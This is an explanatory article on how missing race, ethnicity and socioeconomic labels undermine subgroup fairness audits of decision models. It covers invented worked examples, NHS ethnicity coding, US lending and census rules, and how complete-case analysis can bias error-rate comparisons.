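# Missing Race, Ethnicity and Socioeconomic Data in Fairness Audits

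## What a subgroup fairness audit measures and why it needs group labels

A subgroup fairness audit checks whether a model, meaning any program that uses information about a case to make a prediction or recommend a decision, makes mistakes more often for some groups of people than for others. The auditor may be the model's maker, a customer, a regulator or an outside researcher. For each case, the auditor needs to know what the model decided, what the right decision was, and which group the person belongs to. Organisations usually keep the decisions, but their records often lack the person's group, especially for race, ethnicity or socioeconomic status.

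Health insurance is a typical setting, since American insurers often require doctors to get their approval before giving a treatment, a step called prior authorization. Suppose an insurer uses a model to either approve each request or escalate it to a human reviewer. An auditor who wants to know whether the model errs more often for Black patients than for White patients might find that most past cases have no race recorded. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) had no recorded race or ethnicity for 86.9 percent of 7,166 requests.

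Such models are spreading. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state insurance regulators. Of the companies selling individual major medical cover, 68 percent were using AI for prior-authorization approvals or exploring it. The NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) gives a figure of 29 percent for prior-authorization tools already in production. Tahir's *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) reports that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, is also testing AI to preapprove several services.

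### What the auditor compares

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that it is illegal or unethical to use as a basis for unfair treatment. Auditors usually examine socioeconomic status too, although the law often does not protect it. A group label is the recorded value of a protected attribute for one person, so it can be missing even for attributes everyone has, such as age and sex.

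The reference outcome is the answer that the auditor treats as correct. In the insurance example it is the decision of a nurse who reviewed the same request. The auditor chooses this outcome and can choose badly. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) describes an American model that used health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had poorer access to care, so their costs understated their needs, and the model underestimated those needs as a result. An auditor who took cost as the reference outcome would have judged the model against the same distorted measure, and complete group labels would not have corrected this.

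The table below holds invented counts for 1,000 requests from two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse approves, model approves | 376 | 88 |
| Nurse approves, model escalates | 24 | 12 |
| Nurse escalates, model approves | 24 | 6 |
| Nurse escalates, model escalates | 376 | 94 |
| All requests | 800 | 200 |

The group error rate is the share of a group's cases in which the model disagrees with the reference outcome:

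error rate of a group = (cases in the group where the model is wrong) ÷ (all cases in the group)

For group A this is (24 + 24) ÷ 800, or 6 percent. For group B it is (12 + 6) ÷ 200, or 9 percent. The error-rate disparity is the difference between the two, in percentage points:

disparity = error rate of B − error rate of A = 9 − 6 = 3 points

This number treats all mistakes alike, and they are not alike. A needless escalation delays a patient's treatment, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. To separate them, the auditor counts approval as the "positive" decision and works out two further rates for each group:

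true positive rate = (approved by both) ÷ (all cases the nurse approved)

false positive rate = (approved by the model, escalated by the nurse) ÷ (all cases the nurse escalated)

The true positive rate is 376 ÷ 400, or 94 percent, in group A and 88 ÷ 100, or 88 percent, in group B. The false positive rate is 6 percent in both. So the disparity is that patients who qualified for treatment were more likely to have to wait if they were in group B.

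Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned this comparison into a criterion, equalized odds. A model satisfies it if, among people with the same reference outcome, the model's decision does not depend on the group:

Pr(model approves | group A, outcome y) = Pr(model approves | group B, outcome y), for both values of y

In words, both the true positive rates and the false positive rates must match across groups. Other researchers call this condition separation, error rate balance or disparate mistreatment, according to the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020). Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only the true positive rates to match. The invented model fails both criteria because its true positive rates are 94 percent for one group and 88 percent for the other.

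An overall error rate can hide such a failure. If the model had wrongly approved none of group B's requests instead of six, group B's error rate would be 12 ÷ 200, or 6 percent, the same as group A's. Qualified patients in group B would still face needless escalation twice as often. Matos and colleagues reviewed 63 fairness metrics for clinical models and advise against the ratio of overall error rates, partly for this reason. They also advise against using equalized odds as a single metric, because it merges two kinds of mistake, and prefer that auditors report separate rates together.

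Comparing approval rates requires no reference outcome, but Hardt and colleagues object that equal approval rates can conflict with correct decisions. If one group has a higher proportion of qualified applicants, a model that decides every case correctly will approve that group more often and fail the comparison. Comparing errors avoids this problem but requires trusting the reference outcome.

A difference in error rates does not establish unfair treatment. Suppose the model errs on 4 percent of imaging requests and 12 percent of surgery requests, regardless of the patient's group. If surgery makes up a quarter of group A's requests and five eighths of group B's, the error rates are 6 percent for group A and 9 percent for group B. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues more generally that differences in performance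 between subgroups can result directly from differences between the populations. Group B still has the higher error rate in this example, but the remedy is to reduce the model's errors on surgery requests.

### How far chance could explain the gap

The 1,000 requests are a sample. Another month's requests would give somewhat different counts even if the model had not changed, a variation called sampling error. Fan and Wang (2026) point out in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* that identical observed gaps can therefore reflect quite different true disparities. The common practice of comparing the observed gap with a fixed threshold ignores sampling error. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) complain in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that this practice treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000.

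A 95 percent confidence interval puts a range around the estimate. For a difference between two error rates, the usual large-sample formula is

disparity ± 1.96 × √[ pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB ]

where pA and pB are the error rates and nA and nB the numbers of cases. With the invented counts the result is 3 ± 4.3, so the interval runs from −1.3 to +7.3 points. The "95 percent" describes the method. If an auditor drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true disparity, provided the assumptions behind the formula held. It is wrong to say that this particular interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the truth, though people say it all the time.

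Most of the interval's width comes from the smaller group. Group B's 200 cases contribute about 85 percent of the quantity under the square root, so ten times as many cases from group A would only shrink the margin from 4.3 points to 4.0. The margin grows when the auditor looks at only one type of error, because fewer cases count. The true positive rates use only the requests that the nurse approved, 400 in group A and 100 in group B, and the interval for the six-point gap runs from about 1 point in group B's favour to 13 points against it.

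Real audits often have much less data. In one hospital data set in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), the true positive rates by race are based on 43 and 31 readmissions. The same study reran models under different numerical settings to see whether fairness verdicts changed. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval included the cut-off of 0.05 changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did.

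A significance test measures how surprising the data would be under some assumption, usually that the true disparity is zero. The standard test for two proportions gives the invented table a P value of about 0.13. If the two true error rates were equal and only sampling chance were at work, a gap of three points or more in either direction would appear in about 13 percent of samples. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is 0.05 or less, so this one is not significant.

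This result does not show that the model treats the groups equally. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a large P value means only that the data are not unusual under the hypothesis tested, and that they would not be unusual under many others. Here, a true disparity of seven points fits the data about as well as a disparity of −1. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covers 55 studies and finds such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

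Audits could at least print the interval. Matos and colleagues found that fairness metrics in the clinical literature rarely come with one.

### What missing labels do to the comparison

Every formula above requires sorting cases by group before counting them. Hardt and colleagues explicitly assume that group membership is available, and they set finite-sample error aside. An auditor whose race column is mostly blank can't make that assumption or ignore finite-sample error.

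The usual response to missing group labels is complete-case analysis, which drops every case without a label and runs the calculation on the rest. *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* describes it as the most common approach to incomplete data and the default in most statistical software, so an auditor can use it without choosing to. It leaves three problems.

**Fewer cases.** Suppose only one request in ten has a label, and the labeled requests are spread evenly over the table. The auditor then has 80 cases from group A and 20 from group B. If the error rates stay at 6 and 9 percent, the interval widens to roughly −11 to +17 points, and with only 20 cases in group B the formula becomes unreliable. Some groups may be too small to test at all. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a system turns down 90 percent of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members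 before a disadvantage could be statistically significant, even if the system rejected every one of them.

The people with group labels may differ from the people without them. Suppose that half the requests in each group have a label, and that group A's labelled cases show its true error rate of 6 percent. In group B, labels tend to appear in longer, better-documented files, which the model also handles better, so only 3 of the group's 18 errors are among its 100 labelled cases. The auditor calculates an error rate of 3 percent for group B and reports that the model favours it by three points, when its true error rate is 9 percent, three points higher than group A's.

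More data of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Common tests and intervals assume, as Greenland and colleagues note, that data are missing at random, at least among otherwise similar cases, so the interval does not show when that assumption fails. There is reason to expect it to fail. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* found significant differences between children with and without a recorded race or ethnicity in a set of health records. Even a fairly high recorded rate, meaning the share of cases with a usable group label, does not rule out the problem. About 15 percent of English emergency-care records lack a valid ethnicity, and *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* warns that the unknown codes can make the remaining data unrepresentative.

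Sometimes no one's group is recorded. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, give the example of American consumer credit, where regulators expect lenders to treat applicants fairly without collecting their race, religion or sex. A data set with labels for most people can also lack them for an entire group, for example if none of the labelled cases comes from a Native American patient.

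Without labels, the invented table has only one column, with 1,000 requests and 66 errors. The auditor can calculate the model's overall error rate, 6.6 percent, as precisely as before. But group B's error rate could be anywhere from 0 percent, if it had none of the errors, to 33 percent, if it had all 66. Complete-case analysis is impossible because no request has a group label.

When some group labels are missing, an auditor may use whichever attributes the records do contain. *Algorithmic fairness audits in intensive care medicine* proposes a standard audit on age and gender, because hospitals have that data readily available, while they identify and collect other protected characteristics in parallel. This is a sensible place to start, but if a hospital never collects the other characteristics, its audit will cover only age and gender and leave race unexamined.

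## How race, ethnicity and socioeconomic fields come to be empty

A race field may be blank because nobody asked the person, the person declined to answer, or a clerk skipped the box. The form may also have no box for race, the law may forbid the question, or a doctor may have recorded the patient's background only in a typed note. A field can also hold an answer too broad to be much use, such as "Asian". Blanks look the same whatever their cause, but each cause needs its own fix and can distort comparisons between groups in its own way.

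### "Unknown" in English emergency care

England's emergency care records distinguish some of these causes. The National Health Service (NHS) requires every provider of urgent and emergency care to ask patients about their ethnicity and record the answer. If there is no answer, staff should enter "Not Stated" if they asked and the patient chose not to say, or "Not Known" if they did not ask or the patient was unable to answer. If the provider enters nothing, the field appears as "Null".

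*Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*, published in August 2026, reports counts of these codes in 24.2 million records from the financial year 2023/24. Ethnicity was unknown in 14.91 percent of the records, and the mix of codes depended heavily on the type of provider. Acute trusts are NHS organisations that run general hospitals, community trusts run smaller local services, and independent providers are outside organisations that treat NHS patients.

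| Provider | Records | Not Stated | Not Known | Null | All unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute trusts | 21.6 million | 7.58% | 4.01% | 0.99% | 12.58% |
| Community trusts | 0.9 million | 3.07% | 16.54% | 0.02% | 19.62% |
| Independent providers | 1.4 million | 13.73% | 25.14% | 0.86% | 39.72% |
| All records, including a few smaller provider types | 24.2 million | 7.75% | 5.67% | 1.50% | 14.91% |

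At the independent providers, about 63 percent of the unknowns were Not Known, which suggests that staff often never asked. At the acute trusts, about 60 percent were Not Stated, so most of the unknowns came from patients who declined to answer. If staff had asked every Not Known patient and all of them had answered, the unknown share would have fallen from 39.7 to 14.6 percent at the independent providers, but only from 12.6 to 8.6 percent at the acute trusts. That is a best case, because some were probably too ill to answer and others would have declined.

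An auditor who receives a single "unknown" category can't do this calculation, and also loses a clue about bias. For example, two hospitals might each lack ethnicity for 15 percent of patients. At the first, receptionists often stop asking when the waiting room is full. At the second, they ask everyone, but 15 percent decline, some because they fear how the hospital will use the answer. The gaps at the first hospital depend on the time of day, which is recorded, so an auditor can at least check whether busy hours differ from quiet ones. The gaps at the second may depend on ethnicity itself, and nothing else in the records would reveal that.

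Even separate codes are reliable only if staff choose the right one. A receptionist who feels awkward about the question can select Not Stated without asking it, and the record will then show a refusal that never happened. The researchers mention misuse of both codes as a risk, but they studied only whether the field was complete, not whether it was accurate.

The patients without a recorded ethnicity tended to be younger and less ill. Ethnicity was unknown for 18 percent of patients aged 21 to 30 and 10 percent of those aged 91 to 100. It was unknown for 19 percent of patients with minor conditions and 11 percent of those who needed very urgent care, and for 38 percent of patients at minor injury units and walk-in centres and 11 percent at full emergency departments. It was also unknown for 17 percent of people who came once in the year, compared with 9 percent of those who came more than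 ten times. Staff have more chances to ask patients who come often, which is also why ethnicity is sometimes recorded long after a patient's first visit. An audit that uses only patients with a recorded ethnicity will therefore over-represent older and sicker people who come often.

Records without an ethnicity also had more gaps in other fields. Test fields were empty 15.3 percentage points more often than in records with an ethnicity, and treatment fields 14.7 points more often. The increase for tests was 21.7 points where the ethnicity code was Not Known and 8.0 points where it was Not Stated, which would make sense if brief, hurried visits leave both ethnicity and tests unrecorded. Some of the blanks may simply mean that the patient needed no tests, as with a sprained wrist.

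The researchers then looked for the best predictor of an unknown ethnicity. They used decision trees, which split the records into two groups by whichever variable best separates known from unknown, then split those groups again for as long as it helps. The candidate variables included age, sex, the deprivation of the patient's home area, the main complaint and the time of arrival. The researchers built one tree each for acute trusts, community trusts and independent providers, and all three trees used only the site the patient attended. The share of unknown ethnicity ranged from 0.24 to 37.21 percent among acute trusts and from 2.07 to 99.92 percent among independent providers.

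Site leaves much of the missing data unexplained. The trees' balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of unknown and known records that a tree classifies correctly, was about 64 percent for acute trusts and independent providers and 74 percent for community trusts. Guessing would give 50 percent. Still, missing data that clusters by site is easier to fix than missing data spread evenly over the country, and 35 acute trusts held 29 percent of all the records but 44 percent of all the unknown ethnicities.

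Some hospitals may do much worse than others because staff are reluctant to ask, do not know why the NHS wants the answer, or have no time, according to earlier research cited in the emergency-care study. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues, 2025) describes similar causes for health records generally. Doctors and nurses skip fields when the screens are slow or confusing, tired or anxious patients leave things out, and information in one system can fail to reach the next. Less sensitive information is also affected, and Belgian hospitals often failed to record even height and weight consistently.

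Gurupur and colleagues also cite a standard definition under which a health record is incomplete if it lacks a required data element. By that definition, a record with no race in it can count as complete if the race field is optional. An organisation can therefore report excellent data quality and still be unable to audit its models by race.

### American health records and insurance data

Figures for the United States are patchier and older. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) collects several from earlier research. In two large databases of American health records, about a quarter of patient records listed race or ethnicity as unknown or declined. One New York City health system had no race or ethnicity on file for 57.9 percent of its 2.5 million patients. Neither figure is a current national average, and the gap between them suggests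 that a national average would be of little use to an auditor studying any one hospital.

Insurance data can have even more missing values. Selvaraj and colleagues' prior-authorization requests, with 86.9 percent missing, come from one company, so they do not describe insurers in general. But such gaps often have a simple cause. The standard American claim form for doctors' services, the CMS-1500, has boxes for the patient's date of birth and sex but none for race. An insurer that learned about its members only from these forms would have no race data even if every doctor filled in every box.

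When American records do contain a race, it may be wrong. Tsalidis and colleagues describe clerks who decided a patient's race from appearance or surname. In a survey at two New York City clinics, 33 percent of respondents at one and 22 percent at the other identified themselves differently from their record in the clinic's database. At the health system with 2.5 million patients, 66.5 percent of the people who entered their own race and ethnicity chose different categories from those in their records. That last figure probably overstates the error across all patients, because people who enter their own data may not be typical, and some may have done so because the record was wrong.

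These errors are more common for some groups than others. Researchers who compared the records of people treated at two hospitals found that White and Black patients usually had the same race recorded at both, while patients in other categories often did not. Other research found low agreement between hospital records and patients' own answers for Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American patients. An auditor can therefore put more trust in a comparison of Black and White patients than in one that involves the smaller groups, even if race is recorded at the same rate for all of them.

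Discomfort explains part of why these fields are empty. Staff told researchers they feared the question would seem intrusive, and in one study 28 percent of respondents were uncomfortable giving the information to a clerk. The other 72 percent did not report discomfort, so staff may be more worried about asking than most patients are about answering. Tsalidis and colleagues want hospitals to train staff, explain to patients why they are asking, and let patients report their own race. They also want developers of medical AI to disclose the quality of their race data.

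### Categories that are too broad

A broad category can hide a disparity. Suppose a model errs on 9 percent of 800 White patients and on 18 of 200 Asian patients, which is also 9 percent, so the audit shows no disparity. Now suppose 120 of the Asian patients are Chinese, with 6 errors, and 80 are Indian, with 12. Their error rates are 5 and 15 percent, but the audit misses this ten-point gap because the form offered only "Asian".

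*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) used 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital that had let patients choose either a broad racial group or a more specific one. The study tested five risk scores on three predictions: whether the patient would need a hospital bed, would die or need intensive care soon, or would return within 72 hours. It compared the scores' performance across four broad groups and 26 finer ones.

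Differences within a broad group were often larger than differences between broad groups. Within the White group, the scores did significantly worse for Brazilians on all three predictions. In predicting hospital admission, they did worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadorans. For every prediction, each broad group contained at least one finer group whose false positive rate differed significantly from the broad group's. The researchers adjusted for the large number of comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the data came from a single Boston hospital, so the size of these gaps elsewhere is unknown.

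The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the race and ethnicity categories for US federal agencies. Its 1997 standards had five races and two ethnicities. In March 2024 it merged the race and ethnicity questions into one, added a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, and told agencies to collect data on more detailed groups by default. It gave them five years to comply. The English emergency records still use categories that match the 2001 census.

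More detailed categories have their own problems. About 80 percent of the Boston patients gave no finer group even though the form allowed it, and some finer groups were tiny, with only 250 Cuban patients out of 201,000 people. Categories also vary between hospitals. Tsalidis and colleagues worked on a project that combined records from several hospitals. All of them followed the federal standard of two ethnicities, but some had added more than 100 subcategories. Some hospitals had patients of mixed race choose "multiracial", while others let them tick every box that applied, so the same patient would be labeled differently at different hospitals.

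Changes to a form can also alter the labels over time. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, notes that the number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of that rise to better question design, coding and processing. An auditor who compares a model's errors on "White" patients in 2010 and 2020 could therefore be comparing two differently defined groups.

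### Income and education

Health records usually have a field for race, but they rarely hold a patient's income or education, and few doctors would ask for proof of income. Doctors often record what they do learn in free text, such as a note that a patient is skipping medicine because of the cost. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026) reviewed 17 American studies that used AI to find social problems among low-income patients. Five used natural language processing, which can pick such remarks out of notes. However, notes depend on what came up in conversation, so a patient whose notes never mention money may be financially comfortable or may never have been asked.

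Auditors usually substitute data they do have, most often insurance type or how deprived the patient's home area is. Razzano accepted studies that used either one, but treated both as proxies for disadvantage rather than as equivalents of household income.

**Insurance type.** Medicaid is the public American insurance programme for people with low incomes, so enrolment is some evidence of a person's income. But it also depends on eligibility rules that differ between states. In most states that have not expanded the programme, a childless adult who is neither elderly nor disabled can be very poor and still not qualify. Other people qualify but never enrol. An auditor who labels everyone outside Medicaid "not poor" will misclassify both groups. Insurance type is also useless as a substitute for income data at a company that sells only employer plans, because all of its members have the same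 type.

An area deprivation index scores a neighbourhood from statistics about its residents, and the auditor gives each person the score for their address. England's Index of Multiple Deprivation combines income, employment, education, health, crime, housing and the living environment. Including health is a particular problem for medical audits, since an area can count as deprived partly because its residents are ill. A model that performs badly on sick people may then seem to perform badly on poor people.

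The larger mistake is to read the average of an area as the status of a person, which statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Suppose that 40 percent of people in one district have low incomes and 10 percent in another. A model errs on 12 percent of low-income people and 4 percent of everyone else, wherever they live, so the true disparity is 8 points. The districts' error rates are

first district: 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.2 percent

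second district: 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.8 percent

An auditor who treats everyone in the first district as poor and everyone in the second as not poor finds a disparity of 2.4 points, less than a third of the true one. Most people in the first district are not poor, and their lower error rate reduces the measured disparity.

The fallacy can also suggest a disparity where there is none. Suppose instead that the first district's hospital has old scanners, and the model errs on 8 percent of its patients, compared with 4 percent in the second district, but poor patients do no worse than their richer neighbours. The hospital should replace the scanners. But an auditor who compared the two districts and reported that the model fails poor people would have misidentified the problem, and a remedy aimed at low-income patients would leave out most of the people affected.

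Researchers can sometimes estimate socioeconomic status from household data instead of neighbourhood averages. Juhn and colleagues (2022), whose work Razzano summarises, did this in a study of machine-learning models for children with asthma. They used the HOUSES index, which bases its estimate on features of a family's home, such as value and size. However, a retired couple with a big house and a small pension would still look well off.

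The models did worse for the poorest quarter of children. Their balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for children who did and did not have the predicted outcome, was 1.35 times that of the other children. If the others' rate were 20 percent, theirs would be 27 percent. The poorer children's records also had more gaps, with 41 percent missing information compared with 24 percent of the better-off children's. Razzano concludes that these gaps drive the bias. That is plausible, because a model can't use information that was never recorded, but the comparison comes from a single site and does not rule out other differences between the children. If gaps do make predictions worse, the patients with the least accurate predictions will often be those whose records contain the least demographic information.

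### Laws that forbid the question

Some organisations have no race or ethnicity data because the law stops them from asking for it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about any of those five. The rule is meant to prevent discrimination by keeping this information from loan officers.

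Mortgages are the main exception. When someone applies for a loan to buy or refinance the home they live in, Regulation B requires the lender to ask for race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination. Applicants may refuse, but if they apply in person, the lender must then note their race as best it can from appearance or surname. The mortgage data therefore contain some of the same guesswork as the hospital records.

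Lenders usually have no race data on applicants for car loans or credit cards because Regulation B generally bars them from asking. Better staff training or a more persuasive form can't fix this. The restriction made most sense when the main worry was a prejudiced loan officer. A statistical model can disadvantage a group without using race, for instance by relying on postcodes or on where people shop, and the restriction leaves the lender without the data to notice. Supporters of the rule can reasonably reply that recording race in the loan file would also make deliberate discrimination easier. Regulation B partly addresses this concern by letting lenders collect the information for a self-test of their compliance.

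France restricts ethnic data much more broadly. Its 1978 data protection act prohibits processing personal data that reveal a person's supposed race or ethnic origin, with limited exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2007 the government's allies in parliament proposed a clause to make such data easier to use in research on discrimination, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, struck it down. The Council held that such research could use objective data but could not rest on ethnic origin or race, because Article 1 of the constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion.

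French researchers therefore often use data such as the birthplace and nationality of a person and their parents. They can then check whether a hiring model treats the children of Algerian immigrants differently from other applicants. They can't check this for the grandchildren, whose parents were born in France and whom the data don't distinguish from other applicants, even if employers still respond to their names.

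### The American changes of 2026

The United States government also moved in 2026 to collect less data itself. Since 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against workplace discrimination, has required companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, to file an annual form called the EEO-1. They report on it how many workers of each sex, race and ethnicity they employ in ten job categories. The commission voted 2-1 in July to propose ending the requirement (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026) and 2-1 on 8 December to end it (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). Illinois and Massachusetts have their own reporting requirements (law firm Cozen O'Connor, *Is This the End?*, 2026).

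The commission argued that the form is unnecessary for enforcing the law, burdens employers and may itself encourage discrimination. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, contends that companies used the figures to favour some applicants by race or sex, and says that the agency can still subpoena data when it investigates an employer. Kalpana Kotagal, who dissented, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." They disagree partly about when the data is needed, since investigators have often used the forms to decide which employers to look at, and a subpoena comes only after they have chosen one.

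The direct loss to fairness audits is limited, because the EEO-1 holds headcounts of a company's workers and does not record the race of individual applicants rejected by a hiring model. The indirect loss could be larger, because an employer that no longer has to report these figures has one less reason to ask its staff about their race and ethnicity.

The second change is the administration's proposal, made in September, to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. The census has covered them in some form since 1790. The Census Bureau argues that a shorter form could persuade more people to respond and that existing government records could supply much of the information. Contreras notes that the Bureau could still ask about race in the American Community Survey, its large continuing survey of households. But the Bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed racial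 counts without asking people to identify themselves. Civil rights groups object that officials would then decide people's race from records, which would repeat the problem of clerks guessing people's race, but on a national scale.

This matters especially to auditors because a common way to fill in missing race labels, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), relies on census tables of race by surname and by neighbourhood.

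The census change was still a proposal when public comment closed on 2 November 2026, with more than 100,000 comments submitted. An outside analysis of 52,424 of them found that 86 percent opposed the overall plan, which also covers who counts as a resident, but commenters are not a random sample of the public. According to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), the administration must send Congress a report on the planned question topics by 1 April 2027. Congress has the final say, the plan is likely to face lawsuits, and a new administration could reverse it after taking office in 2029.

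## When missing labels bias a comparison between groups

Missing race labels always leave an auditor with fewer cases. They can also bias the comparison between groups, depending on why the labels are missing and whether the model does better or worse on people without labels.

### Three types of missing label

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a value being missing depends on. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) explains the three usual types using a survey that asks teenagers about cannabis, and the same definitions apply to missing race data.

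A group label is missing completely at random if everyone's label is equally likely to be missing. Suppose a software fault wipes the race field from every patient record whose number ends in 7. Those patients don't differ systematically from the others, so the remaining records are a representative sample.

A label is missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on facts the auditor can see in the records. Despite the name, these gaps can be very systematic. One clinic's registration screen might require an answer about race, while another's lets clerks skip the question. The second clinic will have many more gaps, but every record names the clinic, and among patients of the same clinic the gaps have nothing to do with race.

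A label is missing not at random if, even after accounting for everything in the records, the chance that it is missing depends on the label itself or on something nobody recorded. For example, patients from one ethnic group might refuse to answer more often than other patients at the same clinic because they fear the clinic will pass the answer to immigration officials. A clerk who skips the question when a patient looks upset can cause the same problem, since the records don't show who looked upset.

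One database can contain all three types of missing data. In the English emergency records, hospital site was the best predictor of missing ethnicity, which suggests the data are missing at random, but the same records also include unexplained refusals.

### How large the bias is

Take one group, for instance all the Black patients, including those whose race is not on file. For each patient, let W be 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. Let R be 1 if the patient has a group label and 0 if not. The group's true error rate is the average of W, and its recorded rate is the average of R. Complete-case analysis counts only the patients with R = 1, so it gives

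error rate among recorded cases = average(W × R) ÷ average(R)

because W × R equals 1 only when the patient has a label and the model was wrong. The bias is this figure minus the true error rate:

bias = average(W × R) ÷ average(R) − average(W)

bias = [average(W × R) − average(W) × average(R)] ÷ average(R)

The part in square brackets is the covariance between W and R, a measure of how far two things tend to go together. So, within a group,

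bias = covariance between error and being recorded ÷ recorded rate

The covariance is negative if the model errs less often on recorded cases than on the rest, positive if it errs more often, and zero if the error rates are equal. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit a similar formula for surveys to Bethlehem. They note that the covariance is hard to estimate when some people have not responded. An auditor has the same problem, because the records show whether the model was wrong on each unlabelled case but not which group the case belongs to.

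An equivalent form is easier to work with by hand:

bias = (1 − recorded rate) × (error rate of recorded cases − error rate of unrecorded cases)

A low recorded rate therefore causes no bias by itself. If the model errs on 9 percent of a group's labelled cases and 9 percent of its unlabelled ones, the labelled cases give the group's true error rate on average, whether they make up 90 percent of the group or 5 percent. But when the two error rates differ, a lower recorded rate makes the bias larger. If the error rate is 5 points lower among labelled cases than unlabelled ones, the bias is half a point when 90 percent of the group has labels and 4.5 points when 10 percent does.

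A difference between groups in how often labels are recorded does not by itself bias a comparison. A hospital might have recorded race for 90 percent of its White patients and 30 percent of its Black patients. Complete-case analysis, which uses only the patients whose race is recorded, would still compare the groups correctly, apart from sampling error, if the model's errors were unrelated to whether race is missing within each group. Even so, such a difference is a good reason to check for bias.

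So the three types of missingness do not by themselves determine whether an audit is biased. Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR* (missing not at random), stress that complete-case analysis remains valid when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, as long as it does not depend on the outcome. In an audit, the outcome is the model's error. Suppose Hispanic patients refuse the race question twice as often as others, but the refusals are unrelated to how well the model handles each patient. The labels are then missing not at random, but the error rates are still correct.

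Labels that are missing at random can do more damage. Suppose an insurer's nurses review every request the model escalates, and fill in blank race fields while they have the file open. Two groups each submit 1,000 requests, all of which deserve approval. The model needlessly escalates 100 requests (10 percent) from the first group and 50 (5 percent) from the second. If labels exist for 80 percent of the escalated requests and 40 percent of the others, the auditor sees 80 errors among 440 labelled requests in the first group and 40 among 420 in the second. The measured error rates are 18.2 and 9.5 percent, so a five-point gap looks like one of nearly nine points. These labels are missing at random because their absence depends only on whether the model escalated the request, which is on file.

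The missing labels don't change the odds ratio in this example. The odds of a needless escalation (escalated requests divided by the rest) are 2.1 times as high in the first group in both the full data and the labelled data. Hughes and colleagues list this as a general property of logistic regression, the standard method for estimating odds ratios. The ratio stays correct if the chance that a label is missing depends only on the outcome, while a difference in percentage points generally does not. Auditors can't rely on the odds ratio alone, though, because a ratio of 2.1 could mean 10 percent against 5 percent or 1 percent against half a percent.

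### How an audit can report the wrong sign

The next table shows an invented audit of two groups of 1,000 patients each. Group B has complete labels, and group A has labels for 40 percent of its patients.

| | Recorded cases | Errors | Unrecorded cases | Errors | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 28 (7%) | 600 | 72 (12%) | 10% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 0 | 0 | 8% |

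For group A the covariance is 0.028 − 0.10 × 0.40, or −0.012. Dividing by the recorded rate of 0.40 gives a bias of −0.03, so the audit understates group A's error rate by 3 percentage points. The estimate for group B is unbiased. In the audit, group A's error rate appears one point lower than group B's (7 percent against 8), but it is actually two points higher (10 percent against 8).

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose group A's patients are split evenly between two clinics. The first is well run and records race for 64 percent of its group A patients. Its well-kept records also help the model, which errs on 5 percent of those patients. The second clinic records race for 16 percent of its group A patients, and the model errs on 15 percent of them. All of group B goes to a third clinic, which records race for everyone. These figures produce exactly the table above, because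 four fifths of group A's labels come from the first clinic, where the model works well.

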